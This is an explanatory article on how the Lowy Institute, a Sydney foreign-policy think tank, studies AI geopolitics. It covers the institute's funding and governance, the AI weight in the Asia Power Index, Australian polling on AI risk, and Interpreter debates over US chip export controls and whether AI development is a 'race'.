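# The Lowy Institute on artificial intelligence and geopolitics

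## What the Lowy Institute is and how it works on AI

The Lowy Institute is a foreign policy think tank in Sydney. Sir Frank Lowy, who co-founded the Westfield shopping centre company, set it up in 2003 to mark fifty years since his arrival in Australia. Its staff study international politics, security and economics from an Australian standpoint, focusing mostly on Asia and the Pacific. They study artificial intelligence from the same standpoint, as something that shifts power between states and gives governments new risks to manage.

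Four terms recur in writing on the subject. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *Compute* means the chips and data centres that developers use to train and run AI models. *Export controls* are legal limits on selling or giving access to a technology abroad, here mainly US limits on China's access to advanced chips. A *middle power* is a state, such as Australia, with real influence but far fewer resources than the United States or China.

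### Leadership and politics

The Lowy Institute describes itself as independent and non-partisan. It is legally a non-profit company that operates only for charitable purposes. Michael Fullilove, now its executive director, completed its feasibility study in 2002, and the institute still presents the study's principles as its guide. Two of these are to influence policy and to give a platform to as many views as possible while being "the advocate of none". It is hard to do both, and the institute seems to manage this by letting scholars argue for policies under their own names without doing so as a body.

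An institute spokesperson gave an example of that influence in The New Daily's *The think tanks shaping Australia* (2019). After two reports found that Australia had fewer diplomats abroad than any other G20 country, Julie Bishop, then foreign minister, took notice, and the government opened eight new diplomatic posts. This is the institute's own account, and ministers may have had other reasons.

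According to the same profile, unnamed critics have placed the institute on the centre-right and called it "pro-US alliance", "pro-Zionist" and "pro-military intervention". The profile's evidence is a 2013 speech in which the former prime minister John Howard defended Australia's part in the invasion of Iraq, Fullilove's description of the protesters outside as an "anti-democratic minority", and Frank Lowy's friendships with Israeli leaders. This is thin support for a judgement about the institute's research. Hosting Howard did not commit the institute to supporting the Iraq war, and the founder's friendships are a poor guide to what a research fellow will write about Indonesian technology policy. Of these labels, "pro-US alliance" matters most for AI, because Australia has to decide how far to rely on American chips and models.

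The Lowy family held three of the eleven seats on the Lowy Institute's board in June 2026. Frank Lowy has been chairman since 2003, and Steven and David Lowy are both principals of the family's private investment business. The other directors included a former governor of Australia's central bank, a former chief of the defence force and a staff writer at *The New Yorker*. Their short official biographies mention no post at a technology company.

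### Who pays for it

Frank Lowy's founding gift, the size of which is not public, covered all of the institute's costs in its early years. The Lowy family still makes what the institute calls a "significant annual donation", also of undisclosed size. The institute argues that its mix of funders stops any one of them from influencing its research. Outsiders cannot test that claim without knowing the amounts, and the family that donates every year also holds the chair.

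The Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade funds particular projects, including two maps of foreign aid, the Indo-Pacific Development Centre, unofficial talks with China, and work on India and on Pacific geopolitics. INPEX, a Japanese oil and gas company, is funding a chair in Japanese security, and Duke University is funding a tracker of climate finance. None of these projects is specifically about AI, though the Development Centre employs a fellow who studies the region's digital economy.

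Two websites that repackage official data give a rough sense of the institute's size. CivicGraph's *Lowy Institute For International Policy*, which draws on the charity register, reports 2023 revenue of A$9.0 million and the equivalent of 36 full-time staff. Stoago's *What does Lowy Institute for International Policy do for the Australian Government?* lists federal contracts worth A$410,000 for the same year and a little over A$7 million since 2013, about half of it from the Department of Home Affairs. The 2023 contracts equal about 5 per cent of revenue, but they exclude grants, so the government's real share is probably higher. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Independent review of Commonwealth funding for strategic policy work* concluded that Australian think tanks, with rare exceptions, cannot survive without substantial government money. The Lowy Institute is closer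 than most to being an exception because of the Lowy family's giving.

The Lowy Institute's funding page does not show whether technology companies with a stake in AI policy help to fund it. No such company appears in the page's text, but the institute identifies its major sponsors there by logo, so one could still be among them. In 2021 its corporate funders included the miners BHP and Rio Tinto, the investment manager Capital Group and the bank Rothschild & Co. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a Canberra think tank that works on defence and technology, is more open about such funding. ASPI (2025) itemised its income for 2023–24, including payments from Amazon Web Services and Microsoft.

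The other way a company can support the Lowy Institute is by becoming a member. Corporate and government members get priority access to events, invitations to members-only meetings with visiting political and business leaders, and access to the institute's experts. This access could affect whose concerns the experts hear most often, though it falls short of paying for a particular conclusion.

### Where AI sits among its programs

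The Lowy Institute has no dedicated AI program. In June 2026, its *Research Overview* described eight areas of work, most of them regions or broad fields such as international security and economics. Only one description mentioned AI, alongside terrorism, disinformation and foreign interference. That area belongs to the *Transnational Challenges Program*, which covers how digital technology and AI affect security and society. According to her institute profile, the program's director, Lydia Khalil, has worked on terrorism, extremism and authoritarianism as well as digital technology. The program's earlier pieces on AI include one on AI's threat to democracy and another on how to regulate it.

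Other staff approach AI through their own fields. The head of the International Security Program follows drones and other military technology, and a senior fellow for military studies covers advanced technologies and the war in Ukraine. In the Indo-Pacific Development Centre, Hilman Palaon works on the region's digital economy. He previously worked for the Indonesian government and the ride-hailing company Gojek, according to the Lowy Institute's *People* page. A colleague at the centre covers critical minerals and technology competition. None of the 27 posts on the Lowy Institute staff list in June 2026 had artificial intelligence in its title or stated fields.

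This spread means that people who know Southeast Asian politics or Chinese military forces well can judge what AI changes in those areas, which a machine learning specialist might get wrong. But they will often have to rely on measurements and expertise from elsewhere to judge how capable the models are or how fast they are improving.

### What its different kinds of work can show

Most of the institute's work on AI appears in four kinds of output, each of which supports a different sort of claim. Data projects such as the Asia Power Index, which ranks 27 countries and territories, compare states on fixed measures. They can show who leads and whether a gap is closing, though the results depend on what the researchers chose to count and how heavily they weighted it. The Lowy Institute Poll, an annual survey of Australian adults, is good evidence of how worried the public is about AI, but not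 of whether that worry is justified.

A short commentary in The Interpreter, the institute's daily online magazine, presents one writer's argument and is only as strong as its reasoning and sources. At the institute's public events, ministers, officials and visiting experts speak on the record. According to the Lowy Institute's *What we do*, every Australian prime minister and foreign minister since 2003 has spoken there, which is evidence of its standing with both main parties but little evidence of its views.

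Readers are most likely to come across the institute's commentary. The institute counts more than 18.8 million unique page views for The Interpreter between 2021 and 2026, compared with 9.6 million page views and downloads for its publications. The two measures differ slightly, but the gap is wide. What someone remembers as Lowy's view on AI is quite possibly the opinion of one outside contributor.

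### A host for the National AI Plan

Tim Ayres, Australia's industry minister, launched the government's National AI Plan at the institute on Tuesday 2 December 2025. The Lowy Institute's *Address by Senator the Hon Tim Ayres* (2025) gives that date, but the institute's podcast note, *Senator Tim Ayres on the Australian Government’s National AI Plan* (2026), gives 3 December. The business news site Capital Brief reported a launch on the Tuesday, which supports the earlier date.

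Ayres's *Ministerial Address to the Lowy Institute* suited its setting because it placed AI within a contest between the United States and China for supremacy in the technology, in computing power and in the supply chains behind both. The minister said Australia's adoption of AI should strengthen the country's autonomy. Capital Brief described the audience as leading figures in Australian innovation and called the address Ayres's first major pitch to the technology sector since joining cabinet that May. Fullilove chaired the questions afterwards. Ayres also presented the plan to reporters at Western Sydney Tech Innovators, a local technology group, in *Doorstop to announce the National Artificial Intelligence Plan, Sydney*.

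The launch is evidence that the government wanted people to see AI policy as a strategic matter and thought the institute a good place to make that case, but not that the institute endorsed the plan. Ayres had used the speech to defend relying on existing laws instead of a single AI act. The next day The Interpreter ran *Australia bets on old laws to manage new AI risks*, in which Ian Gribble criticised that reliance and pointed to countries moving ahead with purpose-built rules. The institute describes Gribble as an independent strategic adviser in Canberra.

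### Who writes for The Interpreter

The magazine began as a blog in November 2007 and has since carried more than 21,000 articles by over 2,000 contributors. Some are staff, such as Palaon, who co-wrote a piece in January 2026 on a merger of Indonesian ride-hailing firms, but many are not. Outside contributors on AI include Karryl Kim Sagun Trajano, whom the Lowy Institute lists as a research fellow at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, and William Topping, listed as a consultant in strategy and AI at Deloitte Australia. An author's employer may have a commercial interest in AI even when the institute does not, so the note about the author is worth reading.

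The editors of The Interpreter accept opinion-style drafts of up to 850 words, written for readers who follow world affairs but need not be specialists. They especially value an original viewpoint "with a focus on policy solutions or risk projections". They ask for links to sources where relevant, edit for style and length, and choose the headlines themselves, so a headline is weak evidence of what an author believes. The short format favours confident forecasts and recommendations because it leaves little room to explain a method or answer objections.

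The Lowy Institute's *Terms of Use & Content Supply Terms* state that contributors' opinions are "theirs alone" and that contributors have no authority to act on the institute's behalf. The institute does not guarantee that the content is accurate, but it undertakes to use reasonable care. No single article commits the institute to anything, but editors have complete discretion over which drafts to accept, so a year's articles can reveal something about the editors' interests.

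Of 49 articles The Interpreter published between 13 January and 2 February 2026, only two mentioned AI in the headline or summary. Trajano wrote about Southeast Asian bans of the chatbot Grok, and David Tan argued that nuclear-style deterrence would not stop a race for advanced AI. The rest covered subjects such as elections in Bangladesh, the war in Ukraine and energy in the Pacific. At the time, the editors filed AI pieces under "Technology", but by September the magazine had a separate AI topic.

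### "Claude for Clausewitz?"

The Interpreter has also covered how foreign policy analysts can use AI in their own work. *Claude for Clausewitz?*, published on 28 September 2026, takes its title from Anthropic's chatbot and the Prussian theorist of war. It argues that analysts can gain from using a chatbot to stress-test their arguments, though they do not need one to write. The article responds to OpenAI's solution, earlier that month, to one of the hardest open problems in mathematics. If models can do that, it argues, foreign policy thinkers should look beyond the familiar debate over machine-written prose.

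Some of the suggested uses are modest, such as analysing data, checking facts, compiling bibliographies and synthesising large numbers of documents. A more ambitious use is generating crisis scenarios for an analyst to examine. The article also cites the CIA's reported use of chatbots that play real world leaders, and experiments with AI in war games. These cases show that organisations are trying the tools, but not that the resulting judgements are better. Even the article describes the effects of amateur conflict-tracking dashboards as often murky.

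At least one specialist, Panda (2026), works in much this way. *One Nuclear Policy Thinker’s Approach to AI Use* describes how Panda uses AI broadly and finds that it frees time for more valued work, but keeps it out of the content of published writing. After a meeting of leaders in nuclear policy, Panda had the impression that most were not yet using AI deeply. This is one analyst's experience, but it suggests that the article's advice was ahead of common practice.

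The Interpreter's rules for contributors are slightly different. They allow AI help with research, fact-checking and polishing prose, but forbid using it to generate "the ideas, arguments or substance". Asking a model to critique a finished draft seems to be allowed. It is less clear whether contributors may use a model to generate scenarios, because a scenario it invents may become the substance of the article.

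## What its indexes and polls have measured

The Asia Power Index, which the Lowy Institute has published since 2018, includes almost nothing about AI directly. A separate 2026 data paper compares American and Chinese AI, and the Lowy Institute Poll asks Australians whether they think AI's risks outweigh its benefits.

### How the Asia Power Index works

*Asia Power Index* (Patton and Sato, 2025) defines power as a state's ability to steer what other states and groups do and how international events unfold. It scores 27 countries and territories on 131 indicators, which range from GDP to the number of tactical submarines. More than half of these involve the institute's own research, including surveys of experts, and the rest come from public sources. The indicators form 30 sub-measures, which form eight measures. Four measures cover a country's resources, and the other four cover the influence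 it gets from them.

The institute first puts different kinds of measurements on one scale by comparing each country with the best and worst performers on each indicator. In the usual version of this method, the best gets 100, the worst gets 0, and everyone else gets a score in proportion. If the leading country had 160 supercomputers and the last had none, a country with 80 would score 50. This matters for AI because a country already in first place cannot gain points by pulling further ahead, though its rivals' scores will fall.

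The institute then takes a weighted average of the indicators to score each measure, and a weighted average of the measures to get a total out of 100. Its experts chose the weights after reading the academic literature and consulting policymakers in the region. The table gives the 2025 weights and scores. The last column shows how much each measure added to the US lead or took from it, which is the difference between the two countries' scores multiplied by the measure's weight.

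| Measure | Weight | US | China | Effect on US lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic capability | 17.5% | 87.8 | 86.0 | +0.32 |
| Military capability | 17.5% | 88.9 | 70.6 | +3.20 |
| Resilience | 10% | 84.3 | 70.0 | +1.43 |
| Future resources | 10% | 77.3 | 73.8 | +0.35 |
| Economic relationships | 15% | 56.8 | 95.6 | −5.82 |
| Defence networks | 10% | 81.4 | 18.9 | +6.25 |
| Diplomatic influence | 10% | 82.7 | 97.7 | −1.50 |
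| Cultural influence | 10% | 84.2 | 58.7 | +2.55 |

The effects add up to 6.8 points, which differs from the published lead of 6.7 only because of rounding. The defence networks measure, which covers alliances, joint exercises and arms sales, contributes almost as many points as the whole lead.

Patton and Sato report that the number of indicators, and the differences between countries on them, affect the results more than the weighting scheme does. That seems right for the order of the top two countries, but not for the gap between them. If all eight measures had counted equally, the US lead in 2025 would have been 9.0 points. If the institute had left out defence networks and scaled up the other seven, the lead would have been 0.6 points. Someone who thinks alliances matter less than the institute does could reasonably consider the top two tied.

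Readers can change the main weights themselves with a calculator on the index's website. The accounting firm PwC did a limited check of the spreadsheets and formulas, which might catch arithmetic errors but not a poor choice of indicator. According to the Lowy Institute's *Asia Power Index* (2023), the Australian Government provided the initial funding for the project that supports the index. The results show no obvious bias towards Australia, which slipped to sixth place in 2025. Patton and Sato wrote that its military and economic resources had declined relative to those of other countries.

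### How much AI counts

None of the 131 indicators in the 2025 edition measures AI itself. The nearest equivalent is a technology sub-measure, which makes up 20 per cent of economic capability. Economic capability is weighted at 17.5 per cent, so technology accounts for 3.5 per cent of the total. The sub-measure has eight indicators: the sophistication of exports, output per worker, the number of researchers, research spending as a share of GDP, science Nobel prizes, supercomputers, satellites and renewable electricity.

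The supercomputer indicator comes closest to measuring AI, since it is a rough guide to a country's compute. But it only counts how many of the world's 500 fastest machines a country has, so the fastest machine on the list counts the same as the slowest.

The institute does not publish weights within a sub-measure, but if the eight technology indicators count equally, each is worth about 0.44 per cent of a country's overall score. A rise of 10 points out of 100 on supercomputers would then raise the overall score by 0.04 points, and a jump from last place to first would add only 0.44. The institute marks a yearly change in the overall score as a trend only when it reaches 0.15 points, which would require a gain of about 34 points on supercomputers.

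Movements this small do not affect the order of the superpowers, but they could affect rankings lower down. Australia scored 31.8 in 2025, between Russia on 32.1 and South Korea on 31.5, so a large enough swing on one technology indicator could change its rank.

AI could also affect the index through the military measure, where experts rate each country's cyber capabilities, its intelligence agencies and the technology of its weapons. If the indicators within each sub-measure count equally, cyber capabilities account for about 0.73 per cent of the total, more than any technology indicator. Because these ratings are two-year averages, only half of a sudden change in expert opinion would show up in the first year.

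AI would probably affect the scores most through economic growth. GDP is a separate sub-measure that makes up 7 per cent of the total, sixteen times as much as supercomputers. The institute adjusts GDP for price differences between countries, and on that basis the American economy is roughly three-quarters the size of China's. If AI made the American economy 5 per cent larger while China's stayed the same, the US total would rise by about a quarter of a point. Even that increase is modest, and it would appear only after companies had put the technology to use.

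The age of the data is another problem. The 2025 edition used supercomputer counts from 2024, research spending from 2023 and satellite launches from 2019 to 2023. Data a year or two old is adequate for landmass or the size of a navy, which change slowly. But AI developers release new frontier models every few months, so an AI indicator with the same delay would describe models that most users had already replaced.

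Taiwan makes most of the world's most advanced chips, yet it ranked fourteenth for power in the 2025 index, with 15.7 points. Patton and Sato attribute its weak influence to its lack of formal diplomatic recognition and its exclusion from important international bodies. Taiwan would rank near the top of an index that measured how much each country could damage the AI industry by stopping work for a month.

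### The narrowing US lead

The 2025 edition gives that year's scores and the changes since 2024, so the 2024 scores can be found by subtraction. *China narrows US lead in Asia power index* (Shen, 2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, gives the 2026 scores.

| Edition | US | China | US lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | about 81.6 | about 72.7 | about 8.9 |
| 2025 | 80.4 | 73.7 | 6.7 |
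| 2026 | 78.9 | 73.6 | 5.3 |

The American lead over China in 2026 was the narrowest since the index began. Two years earlier it had been the widest, according to The Nightly's report on the 2024 *Asia Power Index*. The Lowy Institute itself announced a growing American advantage at the time and wrote that China's power was "plateauing". That description has held up fairly well. China gained about 0.9 points over the two years, while the United States lost about 2.7, so roughly three-quarters of the narrowing came from American decline.

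Shen quotes the institute's explanation that the change in 2026 owed "more to Washington's missteps than Beijing's advances". The analysts in CNA's *The US-China power gap is narrowing in Asia* (2026) likewise doubted that China was gaining from the American decline. China did reach 98.4 for diplomatic influence, but its score for economic relationships fell from 95.6 to 91.8.

Most of the known American losses were in diplomacy and military strength. Marston and Sato (2026) report in *United States stumbles* that US diplomatic influence fell by 6 points to 76.7, the largest drop in that measure since the index began. They blame tariffs, the war with Iran and the administration's rejection of international institutions. The experts they surveyed were especially critical of President Trump's global leadership. The diplomatic measure relies heavily on expert opinion, so it can change faster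 than a count of ships or factories, and it could also recover faster.

Ng (2026) notes in *China closes military gap with US, reshaping balance of power in Asia* that the military gap also reached a record low, though the United States is still ahead. The United States scored 87.4 and China 72.1, according to *澳智库：中美综合实力差距缩至2018年以来最小* (2026), a report on the Chinese news portal ifeng (凤凰网). The war used up long-range American missiles and drew forces from the Pacific to the Persian Gulf, while China continued to modernise its navy.

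The institute changes what it counts between editions, so comparisons need some care. The 2023 edition covered 26 countries with 133 indicators. In 2025 the institute added a survey question on how well leaders advance their countries' economic interests, and China came first while the United States came fifth. Unless the institute recalculated earlier years to match, the new question may account for a little of that year's narrowing between the two countries, but it is unlikely to explain much of a fall from 8.9 points to 5.3.

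### The Asia Power Snapshot on AI

The institute has compared the two countries' AI separately, in *Asia Power Snapshot: China, the United States, and the race for AI dominance*. *US-China*, a Lowy Institute article published in The Interpreter on 17 November 2026, summarises the main finding as a clear US lead in frontier model capabilities, driven by US dominance in computing power. The article also discusses chip smuggling and the bills in Congress meant to stop it.

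The second half of the finding may last longer than the first, because a new model can overturn a ranking of models in a week, while data centres take years to build and advanced chips are hard to make. If computing power is the cause, China could match one American model and still struggle to match the next. But Chinese developers could also find ways to get more from fewer chips, which would make a lead in computing power matter less than its size suggests.

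Five days after that article, the institute released the 2026 index report, which appears to take a different view. Shen writes that, according to the report, Chinese AI models now rival American ones in quality. *華盛頓的“失誤”令美國在亞洲年度實力榜上對華優勢收窄* (2026), a summary by the Russian state news agency Sputnik of a South China Morning Post article, includes the same claim. Chinese and Russian state media have an obvious reason to highlight this claim, but a simple misreading is less likely when two accounts include it.

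The word "quality" is too vague to settle whether the two findings conflict. They do if both concern the best model each country has. They are compatible if the index report means that Chinese models are good enough to compete for most everyday work, while the Snapshot is about the hardest tasks that any model can do. A company choosing a model to translate documents may see no difference between the two countries' models, while a laboratory trying to automate its own research may see a large one.

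The Snapshot emphasises computing power, where the United States dominates. The index report, in Shen's account, instead emphasises China's research and development workforce, which is more than three times the size of America's, and credits it with dramatic gains across high-tech industries. The number of researchers is one of the index's eight technology indicators, but none covers the chips inside AI data centres. So the technology score could move towards China even in a year when America's lead in frontier models grew.

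Frontier models are also only part of AI. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race* says the United States leads in building larger and more sophisticated agentic models, which carry out tasks by taking actions, while China leads in physical AI. It argues that talk of a single race oversimplifies what the two countries are trying to do. On that view, the Snapshot's finding is sound for the models it covers but is a poor guide to which country will put more capable robots in its factories.

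### How the US can lead in AI and lose ground in Asia

A single technology indicator has little effect on a country's total score. On the 2025 weights, the fall in US diplomatic influence alone lowered the US total by 0.6 points, more than a country could lose by dropping from first to last on supercomputers. Marston and Sato also report that the measure of how often the United States votes with other index countries at the UN fell by 36.6 points. If the indicators within that sub-measure count equally, this drop lowered the US total by about 0.2 points. A country would have to fall by nearly half the scale on a technology indicator to lose as much.

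Adding AI to the index would not change this unless the institute weighted it heavily. If the United States scored 100 and China 60 on a new AI indicator, and its weight were taken proportionally from everything else, the indicator would need about 4 per cent of the total to restore the 2025 lead of 6.7 points. That is more than all eight technology indicators have together. Someone who expects AI to transform economies and armies within a few years might think even that too low. The institute's weights reflect what gives states influence now, and its measure of future resources relies on forecasts of GDP, military spending and working-age population.

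The index measures influence over other countries, which good technology does not produce by itself. Lee (2026) argues in *China's Plan to Win the AI Race in Southeast Asia*, a memo for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, that developing countries in the region want immediate benefits from AI. Chinese offers can be hard for them to resist even when American technology is more advanced. A government there might agree that the best model is American and still build its public services on a Chinese one.

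Lee's argument is about what could happen, and the index has no indicator for whether a country's neighbours use its AI. Adding one would be useful because it would measure influence directly and would probably change more slowly than a ranking of models. For now, the US lead in frontier models and its shrinking lead in Asia are both credible findings, and neither is evidence against the other.

### What Australians think of AI

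In the 2026 Lowy Institute Poll, 64 per cent of Australians said the risks of AI outweigh the benefits, and 34 per cent said the opposite. Charles Lyons-Jones, the research fellow who oversees the poll, reports that the 64 per cent was up from 52 per cent in 2024, when the institute last asked the question.

A 12-point change is very unlikely to be a sampling accident. If each survey had reached a simple random sample of only 1,000 people, chance would rarely produce a difference of more than about 4 points. Real surveys have more error, because some groups are harder to reach and pollsters have to adjust for them, but the change is large enough to allow for that. Two surveys are not enough to tell when opinion moved or whether it is still moving.

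Lyons-Jones adds that the trend is uniform across age, education and income. This is perhaps the most surprising result, since one might expect young Australians and graduates to be keener on AI. It also suggests that familiarity alone will not make the worry fade as one generation replaces another.

The question is less helpful for learning what worries people. Lyons-Jones mentions job losses and deepfakes as widely discussed risks, and productivity and scientific progress as benefits, but a two-way answer doesn't show which of these a respondent had in mind. Someone who fears for a job in accounting, someone who fears faked videos at an election, and someone who thinks AI could escape human control would all give the same answer. But the first would want the government to help with retraining, the second would want rules for online platforms, and the third would want limits on the most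 capable models.

The figures also don't show how strongly people feel. Only 2 per cent of respondents fall outside the two main answers, so the rest include people who may have been nearly undecided. Someone who uses a chatbot every day and mildly distrusts the companies behind it could be among the 64 per cent. The result therefore doesn't show that a majority wants to ban AI, or even to slow it down.

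Public doubt about AI is awkward for a government that wants Australians to adopt the technology, a goal Ayres expressed when he launched the National AI Plan at the institute. The poll does not show whether such doubt puts a country at a disadvantage. The Lowy Institute's *The AI “enthusiasm” gap is a dangerous misnomer* disputes that claim in the case of the United States and China. Ministers would learn more from a follow-up question about which risk worries people most than from asking the same questions again.

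## What its contributors argue about US–China competition in AI

Contributors to The Interpreter disagree about whether American limits on chip sales can hold China back, and whether "race" is the right word for the competition between the two countries. Some think public attitudes to AI matter as much as chips do.

### The debate after DeepSeek

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a cheap language model that anyone could download, and American share prices fell. The Lowy Institute's *AI: China and the US go head to head*, from 25 February 2025, relayed reports that R1 rivalled the model behind ChatGPT and had cost US$6 million to build, though other estimates ran as high as US$1 billion. Such a wide range made it hard to judge how efficient Chinese developers were.

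The author asked whether export controls had backfired by pushing Chinese developers to do more with worse chips, and suggested that AI progress might not need ever more computing power. American companies have not acted on that suggestion. Kyle Chan, a Brookings fellow, told a US House committee in April that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 (Chan 2026, *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*).

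China has since become less dependent on American hardware. Chan reports that Chinese chips made up 41 per cent of China's AI chip market in 2025, whereas Nvidia alone held at least 90 per cent before 2023. Zhang (2026), writing for the Australia-China Relations Institute in Sydney, sees DeepSeek's April 2026 model, V4, as part of a push for a self-sufficient *AI stack*, the layers AI depends on, from chips to models and software.

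The 2025 article also presented South Korea as vulnerable because it relied on China for five of the six critical raw materials it needs for chipmaking. That reliance may well continue, but South Korea now has more to bargain with. Two Korean companies control more than 70 per cent of the market for the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, according to the Lowy Institute's *South Korea rides the AI boom*.

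### How American computing power reaches China

The Lowy Institute's *US-China: The AI rivalry that surpasses summitry*, published on 17 November 2026, argues for tighter controls on China's access to chips. It starts from the Asia Power Snapshot's finding that computing power drives the American lead in frontier models. If that is right, Washington can protect its lead by limiting that access. The article predicted that Beijing would keep looking for ways around the limits, whatever Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed at their meeting in Shenzhen that week. The meeting did little to ease the rivalry. Chris Miller, in The Straits Times' *The chip war’s next battleground* (2026), reported that it ended without an extension of the two countries' trade truce, which expires in January.

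One way around the limits is smuggling, often through Southeast Asia. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to divert servers containing Nvidia chips. They alleged that the scheme sent about US$2.5 billion worth of technology to China. In October, Malaysian customs officers seized servers with about US$12 million worth of AI chips at Kuala Lumpur's airport.

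These sums are tiny compared with American spending but large for a Chinese company. Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, so the alleged scheme would equal roughly a seventh of its average annual AI investment. It would also be worth about 200 times as much as the Malaysian seizure, which suggests that airport seizures are a poor guide to how much gets through.

Chinese companies can also rent restricted chips that stay abroad. INF Tech, a Chinese start-up, rented them from an Indonesian company. The Singapore company Megaspeed has reportedly run Nvidia chips in Malaysian and Indonesian data centres that appear to serve China. US officials also suspect Megaspeed of diverting chips to China, which it denies. The case drew more attention in November 2026, when Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after scrutiny of his ties to a former Megaspeed executive.

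Renting chips is harder to stop because no chip crosses the Chinese border. Michael Lawler, the Republican congressman behind a bill on the subject, told Congress that controls on physical exports do not cover remote access, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

### What Washington has done about it

The Interpreter article covers the first three measures in this table. The other two moved forward in the weeks around its publication.

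| Measure | What it would do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Remote Access Security Act | Extend export controls to renting restricted chips through the cloud | The House passed it in January; the Senate had not voted by mid-November |
| Chip Security Act | Require safeguards that show whether someone has diverted an exported chip | A House committee passed it in March; negotiators were considering it for the annual defence bill |
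| Commerce Department move of May 2026 | Block advanced chip sales to Chinese companies' subsidiaries outside China | Announced |
| Commerce Department rule of November 2026 | Require licences for large overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies, and for chip exports to five countries | Issued, with a period for public comment |
| AI Overwatch Act | Ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months | Key lawmakers had agreed to add it to the defence bill |

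The November rule does by regulation much of what the Remote Access Security Act would do by law. Stan (2026) writes in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that a data centre anywhere in the world needs a licence to serve Chinese companies if it exceeds 12 million units on an official measure of computing power. That is about the same as 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a model from 2022. American companies are building data centres with hundreds of thousands of AI chips, so the threshold is far below what frontier developers use. But if the threshold applies to each data centre separately, a Chinese company could spread its work across several smaller ones.

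The rule also requires licences for advanced chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, though companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports. Stan writes that the rule takes effect once the government's official gazette publishes it, whereas ABC News reports that it took effect immediately. Investors seem to have expected the rule to hurt Chinese AI companies, since Miller links it to a slump in their stocks.

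The Chip Security Act may be weaker than the Interpreter article implies. The article describes mechanisms on the chip that would verify its location and detect tampering. But the committee's text, as quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026), also counts "periodic on-site audits" as a security mechanism. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that inspections need to be random or at very short notice, because smugglers could otherwise move the chips before inspectors arrive. The quoted wording allows surprise visits but does not require them. It also gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement.

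On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding three export-control bills to the defence bill. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes this as the last approval they needed to be included. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the export-control bills have a good chance of becoming law. Even if they do, Nvidia could still sell China its H200 chips, one generation older than Blackwell, when officials approve a sale.

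Some of these measures have met resistance from industry, including the Semiconductor Industry Association. Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, urges lawmakers to leave the chip provisions out of the defence bill because they would harm the American chip industry. This concern has some merit, because when Nvidia loses a Chinese customer, Huawei may gain one, along with money to improve its next chip. But a government that restricts exports for security reasons has already accepted some lost sales, so a stronger objection would be that the controls don't achieve their purpose.

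### Whether the controls work

The Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* makes that objection. It puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at two or three months, down from 12–14 months, and notes that the gap shrank while Washington was tightening its controls. This counts against the expectation that the controls would preserve a long lead, but it does not show that they had no effect, because the gap might have closed faster without them.

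Chan lists smuggling and access to computing power overseas among the likely reasons Chinese developers have stayed close. To the extent that these explain the narrowing gap, they support closing loopholes. But Chan also mentions more efficient models and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Neither the chip-tracking bill nor the limits on cloud rental would stop Chinese developers from improving their algorithms.

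Chan concludes that the controls have slowed Chinese AI in the near term but may speed up Chinese chipmaking in the long term. Huawei expects to make 750,000 of its latest AI chips in 2026. For now, China's main bottleneck is making advanced chips in volume, because its factories can't buy the best Dutch lithography machines. Controls on those machines may therefore be more durable than controls on finished chips. One of the Senate proposals would press the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on sales to Chinese chipmakers.

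The Interpreter has also published the opposing view. *The quiet rise of Chinese AI inside Western companies* argues that American restrictions may have pushed Chinese developers towards leaner and more commercially sustainable models. Airbnb, for example, uses Alibaba's Qwen as one of 13 models behind its customer service agent. Low prices help Chinese companies win customers, but this is weak evidence that the restrictions backfired, because a company can sell a cheap model for routine work and still lack the chips to build the best one.

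Enforcement also depends on whether the government wants to enforce the rules. ABC News reports that Trump suggested Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, may have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid upsetting relations with China. If so, closing a legal loophole would not have solved the problem.

### Whether it is a race at all

Sam Roggeveen, who directs the Lowy Institute's International Security Program, has never found "race" a satisfactory metaphor for AI development because it suggests a finish line and a winner who gains a decisive edge. He examines the idea in *Is the development of AI really a "race"?* (Lowy Institute, 8 January 2026), drawing on an annual letter by Dan Wang, who writes about Chinese technology.

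Wang traces Silicon Valley's belief in a finish line to the idea of a *decisive strategic advantage*, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Wang summarizes it as a technology sufficient for "complete world domination". An AI far more capable than humans might provide this advantage by disabling a rival's military command systems, or by improving itself until its owner had a scientific lead that nobody could close.

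Wang doubts that the United States could keep such a technology to itself. Chinese developers are behind but not by years, so unless an American breakthrough gave a decisive advantage at once, they could probably match it soon afterwards, much as the Soviet Union did with the atomic bomb. Wang prefers to talk about "winning the AI future", which also involves generating electricity, rebuilding manufacturing and getting companies to use AI.

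Roggeveen points out that the comparison with the atomic bomb can support either side of the debate over whether AI is a race. It mattered enormously who got the bomb first in the Second World War, but it is much less clear that coming second, or even fourth, made such a difference in the Cold War. By this reasoning, AI is a race if it will be a "super weapon" more important than nuclear weapons, and if the United States and China are already in an existential struggle like the Second World War.

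This is a helpful way to divide the disagreement, but the two conditions are not independent. A government that expects its rival to build a superweapon may come to see an ordinary rivalry as a fight for survival. The length of the lead also matters. If Chinese developers are three months behind, an American company would have to build its decisive advantage, and the US government would have to use it, within about three months. That sounds implausibly fast for factories and armies, though perhaps less so for software that can improve itself.

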